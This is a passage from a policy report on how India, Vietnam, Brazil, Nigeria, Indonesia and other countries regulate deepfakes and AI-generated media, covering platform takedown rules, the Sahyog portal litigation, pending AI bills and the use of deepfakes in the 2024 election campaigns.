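The rules twice mistakenly gave the code of criminal procedure as an example of a law that creates offences. On 26 February, six days after the rules took effect, MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) inserted the penal code in both places.

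### One fake picture, hour by hour

Suppose instead that the classmate in the earlier example posts the fake nude of the 19-year-old student publicly on Instagram at 9 p.m. on a Friday. The undressing app should have refused to make the image. The app's owners are abroad and unidentified, and they have added no label or metadata.

If a user uploads an unlawful synthetic picture to Instagram and says it isn't synthetic, Instagram's software checks the metadata. When the metadata doesn't contradict him, the software has to classify the picture from the image alone, which may produce the wrong result. If it correctly identifies the picture as synthetic, Instagram must block the post rather than label it, because labels are for lawful material. If it doesn't, the picture goes up.

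At 11 p.m. a friend sends the student the link, and she reports the picture through Instagram's complaint form. Instagram has two hours, until 1 a.m., to act. The picture only has to look, on its face, like nudity or a morphed image of her, so the moderator doesn't need to decide whether it is real. A caption reading "fake" makes no difference. This complaint process is the best part of the system because she needs no lawyer, police officer or judge, and two hours is about as fast as a human review can reasonably be.

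This depends on Instagram agreeing with her, however, and Instagram at first rejected the helpline's report about fake nudes. If it rejects hers, she can appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee, a government-appointed panel that aims to decide within 30 days, or go to the police.

Platforms have three hours to comply with a police notice, but only an officer with written authority and at least the rank of Deputy Inspector General can send one. The February rules let each force appoint more than one such officer. The police have no deadline for sending a notice. If a woman's picture appears on Instagram at 9 p.m. on Friday, and her local station passes the case to a senior officer who signs the notice at 10 a.m. on Monday, Instagram must remove the picture by 1 p.m., 64 hours after it appeared.

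By then users of other services will have copies, and the victim must complain to each service separately. Large platforms must use technical tools to find material identical to what they have already removed. Previously they only had to "endeavour" to do so. The duty applies only to material removed after a court order or an official notice, so the victim's own complaint, though faster, doesn't trigger it. Brazil's decree of May 2026 gives victims both fast removal and detection of re-uploads.

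If Instagram misses the deadline, nothing happens automatically. The student would have to sue, or persuade a prosecutor to charge the company, and either could take years. The company might well accept that risk for one student's picture, but it would think harder about a complaint from a minister.

Nobody seems to publish figures on how often platforms meet the two-hour and three-hour limits. The 2021 rules require large platforms to publish monthly reports, but these count complaints and removals without showing how long each removal took.

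### The Sahyog portal

Central agencies and state police send removal notices directly to platforms through Sahyog ("cooperation" in Hindi), an online portal that the Home Ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre launched in October 2024. The notices can concern any content that officials consider unlawful, not only deepfakes.

Section 69A of the Information Technology Act already lets the central government order content blocked on grounds such as national security and public order, and a committee must examine each request. Sahyog relies instead on section 79(3)(b), the safe-harbour provision, under which a platform loses its protection if it ignores an official notice of unlawful content. These notices can cover any kind of unlawful content, and no committee examines them beforehand.

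On 22 October 2025, the same day it published the synthetic media draft, the ministry also amended the rule on official notices. Since then, each notice has had to come from a senior officer, state its legal basis and identify the links, and a top civil servant has had to review each month's notices. These are improvements on paper, but the review is internal to the government, and nobody has to tell the person who posted the material. Human Rights Watch (2026) finds very little transparency and few safeguards in the system, and quotes the IFF's prediction that Sahyog would become "the primary censorship tool". In *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, a report for the news site Newslaundry, Singh (2026) describes officials using section 79(3)(b) to make Meta and X remove posts while users get little explanation and have little legal recourse.

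The only figure for how often officials use blocking orders is from before the February rules. Between October 2024 and October 2025 they sent more than 2,300 orders to 19 platforms, about six a day, according to data the Indian Express obtained under the right to information law, cited in The Wire (2026). One order can list many links, so this count can't be compared directly with the millions of videos YouTube removes in India each quarter under its own rules. It also doesn't show how many orders were for fraud or child abuse and how many were for political posts.

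### X, Kunal Kamra and the Supreme Court

X sued in the Karnataka High Court on 5 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Court stayed high court proceedings challenging validity of content takedown orders* (2026). It argued that section 79 only sets out when a platform loses its immunity and gives nobody the power to order removals, so the government has to use section 69A, with its safeguards.

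Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the case on 24 September 2025. He held that the constitution guarantees free speech to citizens, not foreign companies, and that the Shreya Singhal judgment of 2015 concerned older rules that the 2021 rules had replaced. He called the portal an instrument of public good. His point about foreign companies is awkward because the speech at stake belongs to X's Indian users, who don't get a notice they could challenge. X's argument also has a weakness, because nothing stops an official from telling a company that a post is illegal. The notice is a warning if X is right, and the platform may keep the post up and defend it in court, but it is closer to an order if the government is right. X appealed, as did DigiPub, an association of digital news publishers that the judge had refused to let into the case.

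A second legal challenge began in Bombay in February 2026, when Kunal Kamra, a comedian known for mocking the government, and Haresh Jagtiani, a senior advocate, filed petitions against Sahyog and the October 2025 amendment, which they said allowed removals on "wholly vague grounds". Kamra had already helped to defeat an earlier amendment that would have let a government fact-checking unit mark statements about the central government as false. The Bombay High Court struck down that amendment in 2024.

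The government then asked the Supreme Court to take over all four cases. According to The Tech Trace's newsletter *SC stays challenges to Section 79(3)(b) content takedown regime*, which reviewed the petition, the government argued that the two high courts had read Shreya Singhal in opposite ways, leaving platforms and users without a uniform rule, and that more petitions were likely. The newsletter points out that the two rulings concerned different provisions. Bombay had struck down a rule on what users may post, while Karnataka had upheld a rule on how platforms learn that something is unlawful. That is a good objection to calling the rulings contradictory, but it is still reasonable to want one national ruling on a national rule.

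On 22 July 2026, a Supreme Court of India bench led by the Chief Justice stayed all four cases until further notice in *Union of India & Anr. versus Digipub News India Foundation & Ors* (2026) and set the next hearing for 10 August. No later order in the four cases seems to be public. On 11 September, the Bombay court adjourned Kamra's and Jagtiani's petitions indefinitely because of the stay, according to Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*.

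In Gujarat, by contrast, the petitioner, Vikas Vijay Nair, wanted more action against deepfakes. In April 2026 the Gujarat High Court asked Meta, Google, X, Reddit and Scribd to answer his petition and to join Sahyog (LiveLaw, *Gujarat High Court Seeks Response From Meta, Google, X, Reddit & Scribd*, 2026). The deepfake case thus became a way to bring platforms into a general removal system whose legality other courts were still considering. On 14 August X asked the court to change the direction to join (LiveLaw, *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*, 2026). By 12 September the Supreme Court had stayed this case as well, at the government's request (Jain, *Supreme Court Stays Gujarat HC Proceedings In Plea To Regulate Deepfake, AI*, 2026), so X's request is also on hold.

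| Case | Court | What it is about | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| X Corp's appeal | Karnataka | Whether section 79(3)(b) and Sahyog can be used to order removals | Stayed 22 July 2026 |
| DigiPub's appeal | Karnataka | Refusal to let news publishers join X's case | Stayed 22 July 2026 |
| Kamra's and Jagtiani's petitions | Bombay | Sahyog and the October 2025 amendment | Stayed 22 July, adjourned indefinitely 11 September |
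| Nair's petition | Gujarat | More regulation of deepfakes | Stayed by 12 September, transfer requested |

The stays benefit the government because Nagaprasanna's ruling stands while they last, and officials can keep sending notices. They could last a long time. The government appealed against the fact-check judgment in December 2024, and the Supreme Court did not formally notify the other side until March 2026. None of these cases directly tests the labelling and detection duties of February 2026.

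The same court has also been considering larger uses for the portal. Its order of 15 October, Supreme Court of India's *Just Rights For Children Alliance vs S. Harish* (2026), discusses Sahyog in connection with a national database of digital fingerprints and web addresses of child abuse material. The judges wrote that their expectations of the portal were "much more than what it is, as of now, capable of doing", according to Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026). The order also covers proper notice and grievance redress, the safeguards that Sahyog's critics say it lacks. Fingerprint matching is much more reliable than detecting AI content because the software only has to recognise a file that someone has already identified, but it can't recognise a newly generated image.

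### Can platforms detect synthetic media?

WITNESS thinks the rules depend on technology that doesn't work well enough. In its benchmark, detection tools gave inconsistent results across file types and contexts, with significant numbers of false alarms and misses. Its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which checks suspect clips, has run into the same problem in real cases.

Even a fairly good detector does badly at this scale. Suppose, for illustration, that a platform receives ten million uploads a day, of which 5 per cent are synthetic, and its detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine ones. It would correctly flag 450,000 uploads a day and wrongly flag 475,000, so more than half of its labels would be false.

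A false AI label does more harm on a video of police beating a protester than on a holiday video, because the police can use the label to discredit the footage. *India Bets on AI Detection. Every Regulator Should Watch What Happens Next* (Alimardani, Castellanos and Santos, 2026) describes a similar case in Iran in December 2025. Someone used AI to sharpen a blurry picture of a protester facing security forces in Tehran, and the regime cited the AI traces to call the scene fabricated, although footage from other angles confirmed it. India's rules would probably exempt sharpening that changes nothing of substance, as a good-faith enhancement, but a detector that only finds traces of AI cannot distinguish such an edit from a deceptive one.

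Three WITNESS staff members slightly overstate the rules when they say that India is the first country to make platforms' legal protection depend on whether their detection tools work. A platform must use appropriate measures, and the rules describe its responsibility as "reasonable and proportionate", so it shouldn't lose protection over one classifier mistake. It risks that only if it knowingly lets a violation through or fails to act. But the sentence about proportionate measures also requires platforms to ensure that no synthetic media goes up without a declaration or label, which no platform can do, so a cautious lawyer will advise a company to prepare for the strict reading.

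The ministry's case is mostly about speed and deception. Officials say that 36 hours was too long once a post had gone viral and that labels help users tell real content from synthetic, according to Singh's report in The Pioneer. Prasada made the same point about deception to Parliament. The government has approved 13 projects, including the deepfake detection tools Saakshya and AI Vishleshak and a real-time detector for cloned voices, according to IANS' *India Tightens Deepfake Rules, Trains 11 Lakh* (2026). This work is useful, but the government was still developing detectors in July, though it had required platforms to rely on them since February. The same statement counted 1.137 million people at 6,650 cybersecurity workshops, but that figure doesn't measure compliance with the rules.

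### Provenance without a standard

Provenance metadata should reduce the need for detection because it records where a file came from. The most developed open standard is C2PA, whose Content Credentials attach a record of which tool made a file and what each edit changed, with a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. California's law requires companies to follow a widely adopted industry specification, and China has a single national standard. India's rules don't specify a standard, so one company's metadata may be unreadable to another.

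WITNESS also objects to what the metadata must record. The unique identifier shows which service made or altered a file, but not what was done to it. Its example is a human rights group that uses generative tools to subtitle footage and finds its video permanently tied to a platform. The rules probably exempt that case, because they exclude work done solely for translation or accessibility, but the objection holds for anything outside the exemptions. A simple identifier would still be quite useful to the police. In the Assam case, an identifier in the pictures would have led straight to the generators, which charged their customers and so presumably had some information about them. This traceability also worries WITNESS, because nothing in the rules prevents the government from making a company link an identifier to a user's account.

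The rules bar "modification" of the metadata along with its suppression and removal, so Alimardani and her colleagues are mistaken in saying that the rules don't forbid changing its contents. WITNESS argues more convincingly in its own statement that without signatures, nobody can tell when someone has modified the metadata.

The rules do less to restrict generation than they seem to. A hosted service such as Midjourney could have a duty to block unlawful images if it counts as an intermediary, and Nishith Desai Associates (2026), another law firm, summarises the rules as a ban on using an intermediary's computers to make prohibited material. But the penalty is the loss of a protection that a company may never have had for images its own model made. WITNESS expects the burden to fall on platforms in practice, and it wanted AI model developers to add provenance signals when content is created.

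### Notice, appeal and identity

The rules give platforms the usual incentive to remove too much. The Week's *From draft to notification* (2026) argues that the short deadlines change the system the Supreme Court approved in *Shreya Singhal*, even though platforms formally still act on notices. With three hours to respond, a company has no time to get legal advice, so it will treat nearly every notice as an order. The same limit applies to a child abuse video and an allegedly defamatory clip about a minister, and to small Indian start-ups as well as Meta.

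WITNESS's claim that users get no notice and no appeal is true of removals under official notices, where a wrong removal does the most harm, but it is too strong for the system as a whole. The 2021 rules already require large platforms to tell users when they remove prohibited content on their own initiative and to let them dispute the removal, and the February rules keep this requirement. Users can also take a platform's decision to the Grievance Appellate Committee, but its members are government appointees, and its 30-day timeline is little help when the removed post was about an election or a protest.

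Under the rules, a user who makes or shares unlawful synthetic media may have their identity disclosed to the victim, or to someone acting for the victim, "in accordance with applicable law". WITNESS objects that the user gets no warning or chance to contest the disclosure, and that someone could use the provision to unmask a journalist. It wants a court to decide whether to disclose a user's identity. But the provision could help victims. The family in Assam couldn't name anyone in their complaint, and Ajay Devgn got the names behind anonymous accounts only because he could pay for a lawsuit.

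The drafting strengthens WITNESS's objection. A platform that learns of a violation must act quickly, and the listed actions include suspending the account and disclosing the user's identity. But the clause refers to material that only needs a label, not to unlawful material. Read literally, it makes disclosure a possible response to a harmless AI video whose creator forgot to declare it. This is almost certainly a drafting error, and the phrase about applicable law should prevent the worst results. The corrigendum of 26 February corrected two references to the wrong code, but not this error.

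### Changes still pending

The draft that may have confused reporters in August dates from 30 March 2026. In April the ministry added a proposal that labels on synthetic media must stay visible "throughout the duration of the content" and extended the comment deadline to 7 May, according to ThePrint. A notice in the opening seconds of a video would no longer be enough, which would help viewers who see only a clip from the middle.

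A more important part of the package would require intermediaries to comply with the ministry's advisories, guidelines and codes of practice or risk legal action. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported on 22 August that the ministry might bring this rule into force before the rest. The ministry could then easily fix the provenance rules by naming an open standard in a two-page advisory. Had the rule been in force in March 2024, it would also have made that month's short-lived advisory on government permission for AI models binding.

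## General AI laws and bills, December 2025 to December 2026

India's synthetic media rules mainly affect platforms, because the only penalty for breaking them is losing a protection that toolmakers may never have had. A government usually needs a general AI law to impose enforceable duties on the companies that make image and voice generators. Several of the ten countries have drafted one, but only Vietnam appears to have passed it.

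### Why new statutes, and why so few

The clearest argument for placing preventive obligations on AI developers comes from a working group that Brazil's presidency set up in May 2025 to study deepfakes. Its report, the Secretaria de Políticas Digitais' *Relatório Grupo de Trabalho Deepfakes*, acknowledges that Congress had already lengthened the sentence for men who use AI to abuse women. But it says Brazil still had no obligations on generative AI developers that could prevent harm to women and girls. It also cites the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house, which received 67,000 reports of AI-generated child abuse images in the first half of 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025, too many for any police force to investigate case by case.

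The other motive, unrelated to deepfakes, is industrial policy. Vietnam Law Magazine's *Novel provisions in the Law on Artificial Intelligence* presents the Vietnamese statute as a way to carry out the Communist Party's goals for science, technology and innovation. Brazil's bill and Vietnam's law also both follow the model of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sorts AI systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on the riskiest. That model was designed for things like hiring software and medical devices, whose dangerous uses can be identified in advance. It suits image generators badly because the same tool makes birthday cards and fake nudes.

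Most of these laws are late partly because they are so broad. A general AI bill has to settle who pays for training data, which agency is in charge, and how much paperwork start-ups can bear. Legislators who would readily vote against undressing apps may fight for years over copyright. Elections also take up time. Brazil voted in October 2026, and Nigeria votes in early 2027. Vietnam faced fewer of these obstacles because it has one party, whose leadership wanted the law.

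### Vietnam

Vietnam's National Assembly passed a comprehensive AI law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. According to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026), it was the first such law to take effect in Southeast Asia. The Ministry of Science and Technology is the lead regulator.

Article 11 divides the duties on synthetic media between providers and deployers. Providers, who put a system on the market under their own name, must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and must put a machine-readable mark in the audio, images and video their systems generate. Deployers, who use a system in their work or business, must disclose AI content that could mislead people about real events or persons, and must visibly label AI-made audio, images and video that imitate a real person's appearance or voice or recreate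 a real event. Films and artworks may carry the label in a way that doesn't spoil them. Thanh Vinh (2026), writing in a provincial newspaper, says every AI-generated image, video and recording needs a clear label, but this is true only if the machine-readable mark counts as a clear label.

The definitions greatly limit the labelling duty. The translation in Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 1)* (2026) defines a deployer as someone who uses AI in "professional, commercial or service provision activities" and expressly excludes personal, non-commercial use. A classmate who runs a student's photograph through an undressing app as a joke therefore does not have to label the image. The engineer in the Assam case had paying subscribers, so he would probably have counted as a deployer in Vietnam, but a label would have done little to help the woman whose face he used.

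The law left most of the practical detail to decrees issued over the following months. Decree 142 came out on 30 April and took effect the next day, according to a note by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). It spells out the labelling duty, which covers content that may cause confusion about events, people or the content's origin (Vietnam Law Magazine, *Mandatory labels required for AI-generated content*, 2026). During the government's consultation, the American software industry group BSA asked for more flexible labelling rules and clarity about who has to apply them. Since 1 July, a separate decree has required news organisations to label misleading AI content, including written text (Tuoi Tre News, *Vietnam requires media to label potentially misleading AI-generated content from July*, 2026). The official list of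 46 high-risk systems came out the same month (Vietnam Briefing, *Vietnam Identifies 46 High-Risk AI Systems Under New AI Law*, 2026).

Under Vietnam's AI law, violators face administrative or criminal sanctions and must compensate people they harm, and the government sets the amounts. Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) reports fines of up to 200 million dong (about $7,600) from 22 December 2026. But that decree covers the whole digital technology industry, and it isn't clear that an unlabelled deepfake is among the violations it lists. The law also gives systems that were already running on 1 March 2026 a year to comply, or eighteen months in health care, education and finance. If this grace period covers the duty to mark AI-generated content, the makers of the best-known generators have until March 2027 to comply.

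Vietnam's AI law, the only finished one in the group, has required labelling for most of 2026, but no fine clearly applies to breaches. Even if one did, the $7,600 maximum would matter little to a large company, though it might matter to a Vietnamese advertising agency.

Vietnam has moved faster against fakes that worry the state. In May the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, proposed stricter administrative penalties for people who use AI and deepfake tools to create or spread false content (Viet Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026)). A new Law on Data Security prohibits using data, algorithms or AI to manipulate information in ways that undermine national security, public order and safety, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam bans AI-driven information manipulation that threatens public safety* (2026). The ban would cover a fake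 evacuation order during a flood, as most people would want, but it might also cover a satirical video about a party official. The clause is more dangerous in Vietnam because the country has no independent court like the ones that narrowed similar wording in India and Indonesia.

### Brazil's Bill 2338

The Brazilian Senate approved Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024. The bill then went to a special committee of the Chamber of Deputies, where the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, has to write the version that deputies vote on.

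According to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), another law firm's note, Ribeiro and the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, agreed that Ribeiro would deliver his text on 19 May 2026 and that the full Chamber would vote on 27 May. Neither happened, which the firm attributes to political deadlock, a lack of consensus on sensitive provisions, and the electoral calendar. PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026) reports that Motta then aimed for a committee vote by 9 June and a plenary vote by the end of that month. On 9 June he ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still writing the text and Motta wanted agreement with the Senate first, according to O Dia's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). By mid-July the vote had slipped until after the October elections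 (Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026)). No vote seems to have taken place by early December.

Motta's condition about the Senate has a constitutional reason: if the Chamber changes a bill that began in the Senate, the bill returns to the Senate, which can reject the changes. Without a deal, deputies could lose all their improvements to the text. Deepfakes were not holding up the bill, but the two houses were also still arguing about money. *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (Senado Notícias, 2026) reports that experts and government representatives at a Senate debate in August wanted the law to protect journalism and copyright without holding back innovation.

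Under the Senate's text, the data protection agency, the ANPD, would coordinate a national system of AI regulators. Brazil's constitution allows only the president to propose bills that give federal agencies new duties, so the government sent Congress a companion bill in December 2025 to give this part a sound legal basis. Fines could reach 2 per cent of a group's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais (roughly $10 million) per violation.

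The working group reviewed the Senate's text article by article and found little for deepfake victims. Article 19 requires an identifier in synthetic content so that people can check where it came from, but it is in the chapter on high-risk systems. The bill defines high risk by sector and use, and general image generators fall outside that definition. Secretaria de Políticas Digitais concludes that the main generators of deepfakes would not have to include an identifier. Article 13 bans AI systems built to produce child abuse material, so a company could answer that its tool has other purposes. Article 66 protects a person's image and voice, but it is in a section on copyright that the senators wrote with performers in mind.

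### What the deepfake report asked for

The working group proposed several wordings for each gap, and the secretariat picked the ones it would defend inside the government, mostly those that changed the Senate's text least. It rejected a separate article on deepfakes for that reason. It also left out a legal definition of "deepfake" because the bill already defines "synthetic content" broadly enough to cover deepfakes.

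Its main request is to move the identifier duty into the chapter on general-purpose and generative AI, which would extend the duty to every generator. It also wants the identifier to have three parts: a label that people can easily perceive, a machine-readable mark that works across different companies' software, and a cryptographic signature or similar technology that lets the public check a file's origin and integrity. The proposal is better than the Indian rules, which name no standard and don't require signatures, but it would still fail against anyone using an open-weight model at home.

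The group's proposal on sexual images would require developers of tools that generate nude images of real people to get the consent of the person shown, let that person withdraw it later, and verify the identity of the user requesting the image. Developers would have to block any request for which they can't verify consent. Users who prove their identity could still make nude images of themselves. The group considered banning these tools but decided against it because the film industry has lawful uses for them and some sex workers might benefit.

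The identity check provides most of the proposal's benefit. A man who has to show his identity card before using AI to undress a classmate will usually not do it, and if he does, the police have his name on the first day. In the Assam case, such records could have identified the engineer. But they would also show who made which sexual pictures, so a leak would be a disaster. The proposal limits that risk by requiring identification only for nudity and sexual acts. Its approach to consent is less convincing, because some versions rely on the user's statement that the woman agreed, and a man who would undress her without asking would also lie about her consent.

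President Lula's May 2026 decree imposed an outright ban, which went further than his secretariat had asked and is simpler and easier for a regulator to check. However, a rule in Bill 2338 would have a firmer legal basis than the decree.

The remaining requests are shorter:

- Ban any system that makes it possible to create sexual or nude images of a child, whatever the system's purpose, even if the child does not exist.
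- Add a person's right to their own image, including in AI output, to the list of rights the bill gives people affected by AI, while protecting free expression.
- Exempt satire, parody and criticism of public figures from the duty to record the consent of the person shown.
- Make developers assess, before release, the risk that their system will produce fraudulent content using the identity of public figures, accounts or brands.

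Read literally, the first item would ban almost every general image model on the market, because almost any capable model can produce such pictures if someone tries hard enough to get round its safeguards. The report describes forums where users trade ways to do so. A regulator would have to interpret the item as something like a duty to take effective precautions, and it would be better if the text stated that duty. The last item is too narrow because it covers only public figures. It would apply to a fake footballer advertising a casino, but not to the daughter in the earlier voice-cloning example.

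None of this binds the Chamber. Ribeiro can take all of it, some of it or nothing.

### Nigeria's e-governance bill

Nigeria has had at least two kinds of AI bill, though news reports sometimes refer to a single "Nigeria's AI bill". Individual members of the House of Representatives have proposed bills on AI alone, such as Sada Soli's 2023 bill to control its use. The government backs a broader bill, the National Assembly's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025* (2025). Its 84 sections deal mostly with electronic contracts, digital signatures and online public services, and one chapter near the end covers the regulation of AI. Neither this bill nor any of the separate AI bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Bills still pending when the current Assembly ends in June 2027 will normally lapse.

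The AI chapter puts duties on "artificial intelligence agents", its term for any person or body that develops, deploys, sells, operates or otherwise makes available an AI system used in Nigeria, even from abroad. An agent must manage risks in proportion to the danger, keep records that let others trace the system's outputs, publish its identity and contact details, and mitigate risks to people's privacy and their "physical, psychological, and moral well-being". The last duty is the closest to a deepfake rule. The chapter doesn't mention deepfakes or require labelling, although its definition of AI explicitly includes generative models.

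The National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) would be the regulator. It could demand documents, order audits and suspend activities that pose imminent or serious risks. It could also write further regulations, so it could add a labelling duty later without a new statute. After an investigation, it could order an agent to fix a violation, hand over the profits from it, compensate people it harmed, or pay a penalty of up to ₦10 million (about $7,000) or 2 per cent of the previous year's Nigerian revenue, whichever is higher.

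For victims, the compensation order is the best idea in any of these texts, because a woman could get money from a toolmaker through a regulator without hiring a lawyer. She could also sue, since the bill makes agents civilly liable for material and moral damage. But NITDA would first have to find a violation, and the duty to mitigate psychological risk is so vague that it could easily decide there was none. The penalty is also tiny for the companies that matter most here. An undressing app with no declared revenue in Nigeria risks at most ₦10 million, and only if someone can find its owner.

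The bill's general principles, such as safety and compliance with other laws, apply to anyone who "develops, deploys, or uses" AI, including a teenager with an app, but NITDA can sanction only agents. A teenager who misuses AI would still be subject to the police and the Cybercrimes Act, which seems right.

Section 12, which is outside the AI chapter, would probably affect deepfakes most. It gives hosts of online content a safe harbour, which they lose if they don't quickly remove unlawful material that they know about or that NITDA has notified them of. Much of the wording resembles section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, but the Nigerian text doesn't limit knowledge to court orders and official notices, as India's Supreme Court did in 2015. A student's complaint about a fake nude of themselves, or a governor's complaint about an embarrassing video, might therefore be enough to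 oblige a platform to act. Section 12 doesn't require a court order, set a deadline or require anyone to tell the person who posted the material, and NITDA takes general policy directions from a minister. Given how police have used the Cybercrimes Act against reporters, this section deserves at least as much attention as the AI chapter.

### Indonesia, Malaysia and Kenya

Indonesia chose presidential regulations instead of a statute. In August 2025 the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs published a draft AI roadmap and draft ethics guidelines for public comment. It has since been turning them into two regulations, one on ethics and one on the roadmap for 2026 to 2029. Officials expected the president to sign them in 2025, then in early 2026, but he does not appear to have signed either yet. The ethics regulation would replace a non-binding ministerial circular from December 2023.

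Critics say that such regulations cannot carry penalties. This is true of criminal penalties, which matter most, because Indonesia's 2011 law on legislation allows them only in statutes passed by parliament and in local regulations. A presidential regulation can still carry some administrative sanctions. A 2021 regulation, for instance, let officials withhold welfare payments from people who refused a Covid vaccine. The ministry can also block services, as it did with Grok without any AI law. An ethics regulation could help by specifying what a responsible image generator has to do, so that a company knows when it risks a block. It would change nothing for the student in Surakarta, whose case depends on existing criminal offences.

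Malaysia's digital ministry has been preparing an AI governance bill through its National AI Office and had hoped to take it to parliament around mid-2026. The bill does not appear to have become law. Meanwhile, Malaysian victims can turn to the Online Safety Act.

A bill before Kenya's Senate would regulate AI by level of risk under a new commissioner, but it doesn't appear to have passed. Kenya may need the bill less than most countries would, at least for sexual deepfakes, because its 2018 cybercrime law punishes spreading an intimate or obscene image of another person with up to two years in prison. The section includes the term "digital depiction", which fits a generated picture better than the wording of most older laws does.

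### What a victim would gain

The table compares the texts using the two earlier examples, the student whose classmate made a fake nude of her and the mother who received a voice note in her daughter's cloned voice. It leaves out Malaysia and Kenya.

| Text | The student | The mother | Highest fine for a toolmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam's law | A hidden mark in the file. The classmate owes no label | A hidden mark she can't hear | Unclear. 200 million dong under Decree 401, if it applies |
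| Brazil, Senate text | Almost nothing, because the generator is not high-risk | Almost nothing | 2% of Brazilian revenue, at most 50 million reais |
| Brazil, with the report's requests | The app must have her consent and the classmate's identity, or refuse | An audible label, if the scammer's tool complies | As above |
| Nigeria's bill | Possibly compensation from the app's maker | Possibly compensation from the cloning company | ₦10 million or 2% of Nigerian revenue, whichever is higher |
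| Indonesia's drafts | Nothing she could enforce herself | Nothing she could enforce herself | No criminal fine possible |

The mother is poorly protected in every row of the table. A fraudster will pick a tool that doesn't label its output, or re-record the audio to remove the mark. Banks and phone companies are probably better placed than any AI regulator to stop her payment.

### Waiting or legislating

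In its AI governance guidelines of November 2025, the Indian government concluded that existing laws could handle most of the risks and that a separate AI law was not needed yet. Three months later, India had binding rules on synthetic media. Brazil's decrees and child-safety law also came while Bill 2338 was in committee, and they do more for victims than the Senate's version of that bill would. Brazilian regulators have also acted without the bill. TozziniFreire lists new AI rules for doctors and telecoms companies, and a scheme in which the ANPD supervises three companies as they test AI products, though none of this concerns deepfakes.

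Another worry is that a statute will be out of date by the time it becomes law. Brazil's Senate passed its bill a year before Grok began generating undressed images of people on request, and the bill does not address this. Ribeiro told a conference in Lisbon in June that Brazil needs a "living law" (PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026)), presumably one that regulators can update as the technology changes. Vietnam and Nigeria have taken that approach furthest, leaving much of the substance to decrees or agency regulations.

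A living law gives a lot of power to whoever updates it. Nigeria's bill allows NITDA to publish draft regulations for comment but does not require it to. India's ministry added its three-hour deadline without consulting anyone. Vietnam's law lets the government decide by decree what counts as a misleading fake.

The case for new legislation is strongest for companies that make image generators. Police can charge a student who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate, and platforms can delete the image, but outside Brazil's contested decree, very little law in these countries clearly requires the company behind an ordinary image generator to block the request or identify the user. Brazil could give its decree a firmer legal basis by enacting a couple of articles. The working group's report mentions separate legislation as an alternative to amending Bill 2338, and a short bill on sexual images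 would not have to wait for newspapers and AI companies to agree about copyright. Congress might then lose interest in Bill 2338, leaving people harmed by, say, a biased hiring system with less protection than they might have had, but that risk seems worth taking to help deepfake victims.

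## Election deepfakes, from the 2024 votes to Brazil's 2026 election

Brazil's Congress put off its AI bill until after the October 2026 elections, but the country's electoral court wrote AI rules for campaigns in 2024 and tightened them in March 2026. Indonesia and India held national elections in 2024 without such rules, so their campaigns give some idea of how parties use synthetic media when electoral law doesn't regulate it.

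### Indonesia and India in 2024

Five weeks before Indonesia voted in February 2024, a senior official of the Golkar party posted a deepfake of Suharto, the authoritarian president who died in 2008, asking people to vote for Golkar's candidates. Golkar backed Prabowo Subianto, Suharto's former son-in-law, whose campaign had used an image generator to turn him into a chubby cartoon. Opponents of another candidate, Anies Baswedan, spread fake audio of a party chairman scolding him.

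Indonesia's election law didn't mention AI, and nobody appears to have punished Golkar for the Suharto video. In January 2025, the Constitutional Court interpreted the law to forbid candidates from using AI to manipulate their own campaign pictures excessively. That would stop a candidate from using AI to replace his face on a poster, but it wouldn't clearly stop a party from making a deepfake of a dead president.

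Indian parties did much the same. In January 2024 the DMK, which then governed Tamil Nadu, showed an AI video of its late leader M. Karunanidhi praising his son, the state's chief minister. Campaigns also paid for phone calls to voters in politicians' cloned voices. Viewers knew Karunanidhi was dead, but fake clips of the actors Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh attacking Prime Minister Narendra Modi were more harmful because both men were alive and had never said those things. Both actors went to the police.

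On 6 May 2024, when two of the seven rounds of voting were already over, the Election Commission of India told parties to remove deepfakes within three hours of learning about them. The advisory relied on existing laws and applied to parties, although anonymous supporters post much of the worst material. In October 2025 the commission told parties to label AI content, with the label covering at least 10 per cent of the picture, the same figure as in the IT ministry's draft rules for platforms.

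It is hard to say how much any of this mattered. *Boca de IA* (2026), a study of chatbots by the Rio de Janeiro research institute ITS Rio, cites a survey by the International Panel on the Information Environment, which found that people had used generative AI to make synthetic election content in about 80 per cent of the countries that held competitive elections in 2024. Meta said that AI content on politics and social topics made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its services around that year's main elections. These figures are compatible, because the first counts the countries where such content appeared and the second measures its share of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated. Fact-checkers, though, see little of what people send each other on WhatsApp.

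### Singapore and the Philippines

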